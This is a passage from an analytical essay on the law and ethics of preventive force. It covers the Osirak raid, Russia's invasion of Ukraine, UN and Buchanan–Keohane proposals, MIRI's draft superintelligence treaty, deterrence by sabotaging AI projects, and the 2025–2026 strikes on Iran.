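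Historians learned much more about the effects of the Osirak raid after the 2003 invasion of Iraq gave them access to new material. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, and the new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon. According to her evidence, as summarised in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the Iraqi programme was drifting before the raid, political support for a weapon was inconsistent, and the reactor was poorly suited to making one.

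Supporters of the raid think it worked, and Iraq never did build a bomb. A passage on the political science blog Duck of Minerva says the bombing halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out", though the blog adds that Reiter disputes this. But Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the secret programme, so "forever" credits the raid with the effects of later events. A more careful defence is that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route, and that the delay lasted until the Gulf War.

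That defence depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid probably bought valuable time if Saddam was going to seek a bomb anyway, but it helped create the danger it was meant to remove if the programme would otherwise have kept drifting. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favours the second view, although nobody can be sure how long the drift would have lasted. Either way, the raid replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme they did not know about, which the Belfer Center brief warns can give outsiders a false sense of security.

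Osirak also shows how small the legal penalty can be. The Security Council condemned Israel but imposed no sanctions, and Israeli leaders withstood the diplomatic backlash. Those consequences would hardly have deterred a government that believed it was preventing a nuclear attack.

### Russia's case for invading Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin used arguments like those made for earlier preventive wars. In a televised speech, he said that a clash with hostile forces in Ukraine was "only a matter of time", that they wanted nuclear weapons, and that NATO's expansion threatened Russia's existence. He also said that the Soviet Union had tried for too long to avoid provoking Germany before Germany invaded in 1941, and that Russia would not repeat the mistake. That May, he called the invasion of Ukraine a preemptive response to aggression.

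Most of this argument describes a preventive war, because neither Ukraine nor NATO was about to attack Russia. For his formal legal case, Putin cited Article 51 and said that Russia was helping to defend Donetsk and Luhansk, two breakaway regions of Ukraine that it had recognised as states three days earlier. Russia therefore combined the language of preventive war with a claim of collective self-defence. The United States had done something similar in 2003, when it spoke publicly of gathering threats but relied formally on Security Council resolutions.

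The Bush Doctrine probably did not cause the invasion. Russia recognised two new states and said it was defending them in the same week, so it could have found another justification. But a looser legal standard would have made its justification harder to rebut. On 2 March the UN General Assembly deplored Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5. Governments could reach that judgment without knowing what Russian intelligence believed about Ukraine's future, because no attack on Russia was imminent. If gathering threats justified war, they would have had to argue about how likely Ukraine was to acquire nuclear weapons, or NATO to put missiles there, and how much longer Russia could safely wait. Governments that wanted to avoid imposing sanctions could have used that uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

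A sympathetic reader might see Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a response to a commitment problem. Ukraine was building closer military ties with the West, and no Ukrainian government could guarantee what its successors would do with them. This may help explain why Russia attacked, but it does not give Russia a right to attack. Russia stood to lose mainly influence over a neighbour, and the law of self-defence does not protect a state's ability to dictate terms to another. The sanctions did not make Russia withdraw, so even a heavy penalty may fail once a government has decided that waiting will weaken its position.

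## Preventive force with an institution's permission

If every government may use force based on its own forecast of a distant danger, the most alarmed government decides for everyone. One remedy is to allow preventive force only when an institution has agreed to it. This standard changes who decides but does not specify how close the attack must be. If the evidence persuaded enough other governments, they could permit a state to bomb a site that it will soon be unable to strike, or even laboratories working on a bomb that is five years away.

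### The High-level Panel of 2004

Kofi Annan appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change after the invasion of Iraq. Gareth Evans, a panel member and former Australian foreign minister, explains in *When is it right to fight?* that Annan was alarmed by claims that a state that felt threatened could use force and remain "the sole judge" of the threat.

In *A more secure world* (2004), a United Nations panel accepted force against an imminent attack but rejected the right of preventive self-defence that the Bush administration had in effect claimed. The panel acknowledged the arguments for acting earlier, including the harm that terrorists with a nuclear weapon could do and the radioactive fallout from destroying a reactor later. It said states should take such cases to the Security Council, because a state that claimed the right to decide alone would have to concede the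 same right to all others.

The panel wrote that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force. This is wrong about the closing site, where the military option will be gone after a month. The panel could reasonably reply that deterrence still works once the tunnel is finished, and that a rule that restrains everyone is worth the loss of one option.

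The panel proposed five criteria for the Council to consider before authorising force:

- **Seriousness of threat:** the threatened harm is clear and grave enough to justify force.
- **Proper purpose:** the main aim is to stop the threat, whatever other motives exist.
- **Last resort:** there are reasonable grounds to believe that non-military measures will fail.
- **Proportional means:** the scale, length and intensity of the action are the minimum necessary.
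- **Balance of consequences:** the action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

The panel also wanted credible evidence of both capability and "specific intent" before any preventive action. Without the recording of its leaders, the hostile state at the closing site has shown no specific intent, so the Council would have good reason to refuse permission.

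A critique from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that the panel treats real disagreements as problems of vocabulary and ignores states' incentives. In 2003 France and the United States could have applied all five criteria and still disagreed about whether inspections had failed. The panel admitted that its list would not automatically produce agreement. A list can still help, because a government that votes no has to say which condition is unmet, and the proposer can then try to meet it. The objection about incentives is harder to answer, since a government faces no penalty for applying the criteria dishonestly.

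### Penalties for being wrong

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to supply those incentives in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They argue that preventive war can be justified to protect the basic human rights of people in any country, but only under rules that hold governments accountable for their claims. Their scheme would apply to the closing site as follows.

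Before the strike, the defender signs a contract with a diverse group of states and presents its evidence to the Security Council. The defender also puts on record what it believes about the plant and agrees to let an impartial body judge those statements later.

After the strike, that body examines whether the statements were accurate and the force proportionate. This goes well beyond Article 51, under which a state reports on its own use of force without set criteria and faces no consequences if the report is unfavourable.

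**Penalties** would depend on the findings. If the strike was unjustified, the state that launched it might have to pay compensation, and if it had occupied the other country, it would lose much of its say in governing there. Governments that opposed a justified strike would also face sanctions. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept an equivalent burden, such as serving as medics. Because a powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it place assets in escrow with a third party beforehand. The United States and Iran used escrow to settle the hostage crisis in 1981.

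If the Council blocks the strike, the defender can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own requirements for evidence and review.

The penalties are meant to make a government's claims more credible. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof's paper on used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay what a good one is worth. The owner of a good car can offer a guarantee with little risk of having to pay out. Similarly, a government that is honest about its intelligence risks less by accepting the penalties than one that is bluffing.

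The review would work well for a claim like the one about Iraq, because inspectors can look for weapons that a government said were there. It would work less well for an estimate of probability. If the defender puts the risk from the closing site at 2 per cent and reviewers find no plan to attack anyone, the estimate may still have been right, so they would have to judge whether the evidence supported 2 per cent rather than 0.5. Reviewers could enter Iraq because the invaders occupied it, but after an air strike they would need permission from the state that had just been bombed.

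*Governing the Preventive Use of Force*, a 2005 reply in the same journal, argues that Buchanan and Keohane never show why a state becomes morally liable to attack for aggression it is merely expected to commit. They do cite the criminal law of conspiracy, which punishes people for agreeing to commit a crime before they carry it out. The comparison fits the case of the closing site if the defender has the recording. Without it, the hostile leaders resemble a man who has bought a gun and is known to dislike his neighbour, and careful procedure doesn't make them conspirators.

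### Veto, delay, secrecy and bias

The example of the hundred weapons programmes can show what voting adds. Suppose fifteen governments assess the same programme independently and vote honestly. As before, each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a 0.5 per cent risk for a 2 per cent risk, which is high enough to justify a strike, and a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating a real 2 per cent risk.

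| Who can authorise a strike | Chance of bombing a low-risk programme | Chance of bombing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the fifteen | 79% | Almost 100% |
| One particular government | 10% | 90% |
| Any nine of the fifteen | About 3 in a million | Over 99.9% |
| Nine of the fifteen, with five able to veto | About 1 in 8 million | 59% |

A majority vote corrects both kinds of error. The veto adds almost no protection against needless strikes, and it blocks 41 per cent of the justified ones even though every government votes in good faith. These figures assume that the governments judge independently. If all fifteen rely on the same intelligence report from the state that wants to strike, they will make the same mistake, and the chance of bombing a low-risk programme goes back to 10 per cent.

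In practice, permanent members also use the veto to protect their friends and interests, but there is still a case for it. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. The United Nations panel saw no practical way to remove the veto. It proposed holding a public, non-binding vote first, so that a permanent member would have to show its position before blocking anything. A "no" in that vote would not count as a veto.

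A permanent member that attacked without good reason could also try to veto the review of its own conduct. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the Council decide in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural matters need only nine votes and cannot be vetoed. But a permanent member could veto that earlier decision, so all five would have to accept the scheme before they knew whom it would hurt.

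The coalition of democracies avoids a Chinese or Russian veto by leaving both countries out, but they would probably see it as a hostile alliance. Its members would also share some biases, partly because their leaders answer to voters who don't live near the plant.

Delay is a serious problem when there is little time to act. The Council took nearly four months to authorise force after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, even though the invasion was open. The defender at the closing site has one month, and a public debate would prompt the builders to dig faster. The defender could bring its case when the tunnel is barely begun, but the evidence would then be weaker. Buchanan and Keohane recognise this trade-off. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop.

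Secrecy makes it hard for the Council to judge the evidence independently. If the defender plays a secret recording to the Council, a member friendly to the hostile state may work out who made it. If the defender shows only a summary, the other members must trust that the summary is accurate. An institution with its own inspectors would depend less on what one government is willing to reveal.

Voters may also have reasons unrelated to the threat, such as trade or an alliance. Penalties for mistaken opposition would discourage some of this, but they might also frighten small states into supporting a powerful one. States have at least a financial reason to seek approval. According to Buchanan and Keohane, other countries paid about 80 per cent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorised, while the United States was paying more than 80 per cent of the cost of the unauthorised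 2003 war.

### A treaty that permits force against AI projects

A draft treaty on superintelligence from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, includes advance permission for force. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who present the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe that building it with anything like current methods risks human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, restricts some research and inspects large clusters of AI chips. The ban would apply to training runs starting at 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

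Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. The member needs credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the coalition, "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" forbidden activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence. Several limits apply:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member first tries measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
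- The member may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical".
- It must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
- An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards and can call for sanctions if it was unnecessary or excessive.

In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

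The draft cites Article 51 and speaks of "pre-emptive actions", but training an AI system is not an armed attack, so most of these strikes would be preventive in the usual sense. The draft requires the forbidden project to be under way or imminent, though any catastrophe might come much later. Applying the test to the project is clever because inspectors can look for a project more easily than for an intention to attack, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. But somebody still has to judge whether the activities are "aimed at" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much computing power makes a system dangerous, and they cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year.

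The treaty permits a class of actions in advance, and each member decides for itself when the conditions are met. No vote is needed before a strike, which makes the process much faster than the Security Council's. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection. The drafters hope that members will wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can make them. Inspections require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, could each veto inspections of their own sites, just as they can veto resolutions in the Security Council.

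The treaty is weakest against states that never signed it. Buchanan and Keohane point out that under Article 103 the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, so a promise among members not to call a strike aggression would not make the strike lawful against an outsider. The drafters cite precedents such as the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly American and Israeli, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, but neither had clear authorisation from the Security Council. A member may leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it must give up its large chip clusters and remains a possible target. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

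### Deterrence by sabotage

Other writers think that threats could restrain AI projects before any treaty exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the methods could include cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on them and their power supply.

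MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it can produce a weapon. If the threat fails, carrying it out means striking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this preemption and defends it as self-defence, on the grounds that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate everyone else. The original paper's word, "preventive", is more accurate, because a state may want superintelligence without planning to attack anybody.

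The trigger they propose is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis, one of the treaty's drafters, objects that superintelligence might follow within only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that rivals can see dangerous progress and stop it in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney doubt, among other things, that one country could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage.

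If they are right, a state might sabotage a project that was never going to threaten it. Such mistakes are likely with AI, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect rivals to reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Some states may also be unable to sabotage a data centre secretly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think such a state could see few alternatives to escalation, though they add that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

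Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but attribute them to the race itself. They want states to discuss their thresholds, escalate in small steps and let one another verify what their data centres are doing. MAIM would then look much like the enforcement half of a treaty. Without these measures, any state that is alarmed enough may strike, as in the first row of the table. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, describes such a regime as one that may emerge by default but whose stability is very uncertain.

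### Restraint by the stronger state

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for a way to overcome the commitment problem. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival, so that those adversaries would have less reason to start a preventive war.

Ordinary signals of goodwill fail because an aggressive government can gain more from avoiding war than a peaceful government does. Suppose a peaceful American government would gain 20 by avoiding a war, while an aggressive one would gain 100 because peace gives it time to build an AI with which to dominate its rivals. Both governments would give up 10 to signal goodwill, so the rivals would learn nothing from that signal. If the signal required giving up 50, only the aggressive government would send it.

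A deposit works better, because a government that keeps its promise gets it back. To deter the aggressive government, though, the deposit would have to be worth more than domination. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country, where Americans could use them remotely but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. They concede that the gains from dominance might far exceed any politically possible deposit, and that a sufficiently powerful United States might simply take the chips back. A sincere promise may also fail when new leaders take office.

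They are more hopeful about reassurance if adversaries are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, the same chance that the United States will get it first, and the same chance that it would then threaten the rival's survival. The combined risk to the rival's survival is 12.5 per cent. Measures such as giving Congress more control over first strikes might halve the last figure, bringing the combined risk to about 6 per cent. That could be enough to make war look like the worse choice, even if the rival is not fully reassured.

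### What agreement in advance adds

Suppose the hostile state at the closing site had signed a treaty that opened all its underground plants to inspectors and allowed force, as a last resort, if it shut them out. If it then refuses to admit them, the defender still doesn't know whether the state would ever use a bomb. But other governments can confirm the refusal, and the hostile state knew that refusing could lead to force. It can also end the threat of attack by letting the inspectors in. A state accused on the basis of a forecast has no similar way to end the threat, because it can't prove what it won't do in five years.

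The treaty partly answers the objection about liability, because the hostile state has broken an obligation it accepted. Civilians living near the plant did not agree to the treaty, so harm to them still needs a separate justification. The agreement also does not make the underlying forecast more accurate. If the treaty's members are wrong about how dangerous such plants are, they will jointly enforce a rule based on that mistake.

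When a coalition permits force against a state that never signed the coalition's treaty, its permission adds only the judgement of more governments. The value of that judgement depends on whether those governments have examined the evidence themselves.

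## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026, tested against each standard

No institution authorised Israel and the United States to attack Iran in June 2025, or to begin a larger campaign in February 2026. The two governments decided for themselves that Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were too dangerous to leave alone. Some of Iran's nuclear sites lay deep underground, and Israel argued that it was running out of time to stop the nuclear programme, so the facts resemble those of the closing site.

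### The attacks and their aftermath

Early on 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile stores and airfields, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (Just Security, 2025), by the law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, cites media reports of about 200 aircraft in the first wave, along with drones launched from secret bases inside Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones back, some at Israeli cities. On 22 June the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later.

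On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, although American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet the following week. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American forces and against Gulf states that had taken no part, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. In March, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) put the region's death toll at nearly 2,000.

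A ceasefire followed in April, when Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation at talks in Islamabad. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. It gave them an extendable sixty days to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and an end to American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. That month an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the strait. Both sides then exchanged strikes for several days before agreeing to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

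Diplomats were still in contact in November, but on 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, Iran was still claiming attacks on shipping, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in March.

### What was known about Iran's weapons and intentions

In June 2025 Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it had enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium to 60 per cent purity and could within days have reached the 90 per cent that bomb-makers usually want. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had said in April that Iran was "months, not years" from having a weapon. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations.

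The evidence about Iran's intentions was weaker. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iranians were discussing nuclear weapons more openly, which probably encouraged officials who wanted them. Israel said it had intelligence of secret weapons experiments and of a plan to destroy Israel.

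The June 2025 strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back. President Donald Trump said that they had "obliterated" the nuclear sites, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said shortly before the 2026 campaign that Iran was "not enriching right now". But Iran expelled IAEA inspectors soon after the strikes, and in March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that he could no longer be sure where the enriched uranium was. Outsiders knew less about the programme than they had before the bombing, as had happened in Iraq after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981.

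The 2026 campaign did much more damage to Iran's armed forces. After two weeks, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, said that American and Israeli aircraft had struck over 15,000 targets. But the campaign did not settle the nuclear question. Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026) reports that Washington later offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The offer suggests that American intelligence still had large gaps.

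### The standards applied to June 2025

The same facts give different results under different standards:

| Standard | Israel's attack of June 2025 | The campaign of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Force only after an armed attack | Fails, unless attacks by groups that Iran supported count as Iran's own | Fails, since Washington identified no Iranian attack after June 2025 |
| Caroline test | Fails, with talks due in two days | Fails, with talks due the next week |
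| Last-chance test | Disputed | Very probably fails |
| Gathering threat | Passes Bush's version, but probably fails Rice's stricter conditions | The same |
| Security Council permission | None | None |

Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, but those attacks were long over by June 2025. Israel has a better argument based on the armed groups that Iran supports. The Houthis in Yemen and Hamas in Gaza were still firing rockets at Israel almost daily, and a state that is "substantially involved" in such attacks may itself be responsible for an armed attack. The law professor Adil Haque, in Just Security's *Indefensible* (2025), replies that Israel did not aim its strikes at these groups or their supply lines. Bombing an enrichment plant does little to stop a rocket from Yemen, so the rocket attacks would not make the bombing necessary even if Iran was responsible for them.

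The scheduled talks are the main difficulty in meeting the Caroline test. American and Iranian negotiators planned to meet in Oman on 15 June, and Trump had said that an Israeli attack "would blow it". A government with two days until the next meeting has some choice of means, even if it expects the meeting to fail.

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, classed Israel's attack as preventive, a category most international lawyers consider "legally untenable", Middle East Eye reported. He called the attack "almost certainly illegal" on the known facts.

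Michael Schmitt, writing in Articles of War three days after the attack, agreed that it failed the older, time-based test. Under his last-chance test, he thought a claim of lawfulness was "colorable, but not incontestable", meaning plausible but open to dispute. He had to read all three of his conditions generously, counting old threats as a decision to attack and a likely future weapon as capability.

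Schmitt had the most trouble deciding whether Israel's last opportunity to act was closing. Iran could hide a weapon underground once it had one, and Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the previous October. A paper in the lawyers' journal *JUSTICE* adds that Iran was working to rebuild them. But the talks offered an alternative to force, as did a finding by the inspectors that should have sent the matter to the Security Council. Israel's ambassador in Washington said that Iran had no intention of giving up its programme. Schmitt thought that if this was right, the last opportunity could reasonably be said to be closing, but he accepted that Israel might have acted too soon. One generous reading of the test might be fair when a state's survival is at stake, but combining three would weaken it severely.

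Haque's strongest objection concerns intent. Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and Iran has none, so a nuclear attack on Israel would have meant Iran's own destruction. Cohen and Shany doubt that this would deter leaders with such an extreme religious ideology. Nobody can rule out that Iran's leaders would be undeterred, but Khamenei's threats are poor evidence of it, because a leader can want to destroy an enemy without being willing to die to do it.

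Nicholas Tsagourias goes further than Schmitt, arguing in Articles of War that the attack was lawful and met the imminence requirement even when measured by time. He relies on Israel's intelligence, earlier attacks by Iran and its allies, and Grossi's estimate that Iran could have a weapon in "months, not years". But a state that could build a weapon in months might use it years later or never. Tsagourias admits that no scientific method can prove imminence, and says that leaders must also weigh the consequences of doing nothing. That is sensible advice for leaders, but any government that fears a rival's weapons could use the same reasoning to justify an attack.

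The gathering-threat standard fits Israel's case best. Iran was hostile, secretive and close to having the material for a bomb, the kind of threat Bush had in mind in 2002. But Condoleezza Rice's conditions required a state to exhaust other means first, and it is hard to say that Israel and the United States had.

The legality of the American strikes of 22 June depends largely on the same judgment, because Washington said it was defending Israel. The United States could help Israel if Israel was acting lawfully, but if Israel was the aggressor, Iran had a right to defend itself and helping Israel against that defence would also be unlawful. Even then, Schmitt notes, states may help to stop unlawful attacks on civilians, and Iran's missiles were reportedly aimed at population centres as well as military targets. This exception justifies shooting down missiles much more easily than bombing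 Fordow.

### Schmitt and Dunlap on the 2026 campaign

In February 2026, before the new campaign began, Schmitt and two colleagues concluded that an American strike "under the current circumstances" would be unlawful. The Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026) quotes their reference to Iran's "damaged nuclear program". Schmitt's 2025 assessment had concerned an Israeli attack rather than an American one, but the damage probably matters more than that difference. A state with a damaged programme needs longer to build a weapon, which gives its enemies more time to find another solution. To the extent that the June 2025 strikes set the programme back, they also weakened the legal case for striking again.

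Milanovic was firmer, telling Middle East Eye that there was no imminent Iranian attack on either country "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". Hours before the campaign began, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed never to have nuclear material that could create a bomb. Inspectors would have had to verify compliance, but the promise makes it harder to argue that diplomatic options had run out.

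Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defends the campaign in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*. He argues that the United States was already in an armed conflict with Iran, that Iran posed an imminent threat in the modern sense, and that its rulers' massacre of protesters in January 2026 may have justified intervention.

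Dunlap bases his argument for imminence on the scale of a nuclear attack and the shrinking opportunity to prevent one. Iran's air defences were weak, but it was trying to buy new ones from China and Russia. He also quotes Rubio, who said that in "about a year or a year and a half" Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it.

Rubio's estimate describes a gathering threat well, but it undermines the last-chance argument. If Iran was at least a year from immunity, 28 February was not the last opportunity to stop it. Attacking early may have had military advantages, including fewer pilot losses and more accurate bombing, but these show only that it was a good time to strike.

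Dunlap supports his humanitarian argument by citing NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which many lawyers thought morally justified, but he acknowledges that most of them also considered it unlawful. The timing of the strikes also weakens the argument. An intervention to stop a massacre would normally begin while the massacre was going on, but D'Alessandra notes that the killing of protesters peaked about a month before the strikes.

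### How the American explanation changed

The United States first explained the strikes to the Security Council in a letter of 27 June 2025. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) called them collective self-defence of Israel and said they were also meant to protect American interests. Their aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and remove the threat that it "obtains and uses a nuclear weapon". The letter does not contain the word "imminent". Apart from its references to past attacks, its argument is close to one for preventive force, because it concerns a weapon that Iran did not yet have.

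When the 2026 campaign began, American officials offered several explanations. Trump said Iran was "going to attack first". Rubio suggested that Israel might have attacked alone and Iran would then have retaliated against American forces. On that account, the danger was imminent only because an ally was about to create it. Rubio later withdrew the account. The White House's report to Congress on 2 March did not mention an imminent attack.

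The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the campaign as "the latest stage" of a continuing armed conflict that it said the US had already addressed in its June 2025 letter. The June letter, however, had described only the conflict between Israel and Iran in those terms. The March letter still mentioned imminence, but said that any analysis of it must consider decades of Iranian misconduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

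In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer who helped draft such letters, objects that no right of self-defence lasts for 47 years. A long record of violence may make a new attack more likely, but it can't by itself show that one is coming.

On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's Legal Adviser, wrote in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". The department posted his statement on its website without sending it to the media, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026).

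### The continuing-conflict argument

Rubinstein's reasoning has five steps:

1. Iran attacked the United States and Israel repeatedly, both directly and through armed groups it supported.
2. These attacks created an armed conflict, which existed by June 2025 at the latest and in which the United States and Israel were lawfully defending themselves.
3. An armed conflict ends only when the fighting has stopped with some permanence, so that nobody can reasonably expect it to resume.
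4. The ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause, because the parties made no agreement to end the conflict and all continued to plan for more fighting.
5. A state in a continuing conflict does not have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

The campaign of February 2026 would then need no new justification. Israel takes the same position. The Israeli military's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) describes the campaign as part of a conflict that Iran had waged for years. According to *JUSTICE*, Israel also sees no need to apply the rules on resorting to force to its attack of June 2025.

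The argument's central point is sensible. A writer in Lawfare points out that a state already at war may lawfully destroy an enemy tank parked far behind the front, even though the tank threatens nobody at that moment. Nobody expects an army to prove before each air strike that another attack is imminent. Yoram Dinstein went further, holding that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until the enemy is no longer a serious military threat.

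Replying in Just Security, Finucane first notes that Trump announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025 and that the State Department listed it in October among eight wars he had ended. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the government's claim the following April that the war never ended.

His main objection is that Rubinstein confuses an armed conflict with an armed attack. Lawyers define "armed conflict" broadly so that the rules protecting prisoners and civilians apply as early and for as long as possible. The capture of a single soldier can be enough to start one. An armed attack has to be much more serious, because it gives the victim a right to use force. If any armed conflict gave a state that right, it could lawfully begin a bombing campaign over one captured soldier.

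Finucane uses Ukraine to illustrate the problem. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but hardly anyone thinks this made Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful. Haque had already argued that if a continuing conflict permits force, it permits force by both sides, in which case Iran could lawfully have attacked Israel on 11 June 2025.

Rubinstein can answer that the argument helps only the side that was defending itself. But then he has to show who attacked first, and his statement gives several possible starting dates. Iran's barrage of April 2024, for instance, followed an Israeli strike that killed Iranian officials in Damascus. The argument was meant to remove the need to identify a recent or imminent attack, but it still depends on identifying an earlier one.

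For the last step, Rubinstein quotes a 2016 speech by his predecessor Brian Egan, who said that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before every later action. But Egan was talking about armed groups, and he did not say that necessity and proportionality cease to apply. An American government framework from the same year says that both requirements can still limit force during a conflict. Rubinstein argues, as a fallback, that the campaign would satisfy them. Finucane disagrees, mainly because the talks had not reached a dead end.

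Schmitt offers a better rule for pauses in fighting. He accepted in 2025 that Israel and Iran had long been in an armed conflict, and that a defender can keep fighting while hostilities are fairly continuous. But he thought a state should justify its use of force again if the nature of the conflict changes significantly after a lull. The bombing of Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 was such a change. The case for requiring a new justification is even stronger for the 2026 strikes, which followed eight months of ceasefire and included an attempt to kill Iran's leadership.

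Rubinstein's continuing-conflict argument would weaken the imminence standard more than the last-chance test does. Under the last-chance test, a government must at least claim that it is about to lose its chance to act. The continuing-conflict argument requires only an old attack and an unstable ceasefire. Suppose the defender and the hostile state in the closing-site case had exchanged missiles three years earlier and had never formally made peace. The defender could bomb the plant at any time, without evidence of a planned attack and without waiting for the last month. With the same history, it could also bomb the laboratories in the five-year-bomb case.

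Many rivals have unfinished conflicts of this kind. An armistice stopped the Korean War in 1953, but North and South Korea have never signed a peace treaty. Both have continued to prepare for war, so a government could argue that more fighting has always remained likely. The argument would also make ceasefires less useful, because either side could attack again without having to justify a new war.

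Rubinstein discusses imminence anyway, writing in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to stop a nuclear attack would be before a hostile state "obtains a nuclear weapon". That reverses Schmitt's capability condition, since the absence of a weapon becomes a reason to strike. In 1981, after Osirak, the United States said that even possessing the means to destroy another state was not enough to justify a strike.

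### Mild reactions and customary law

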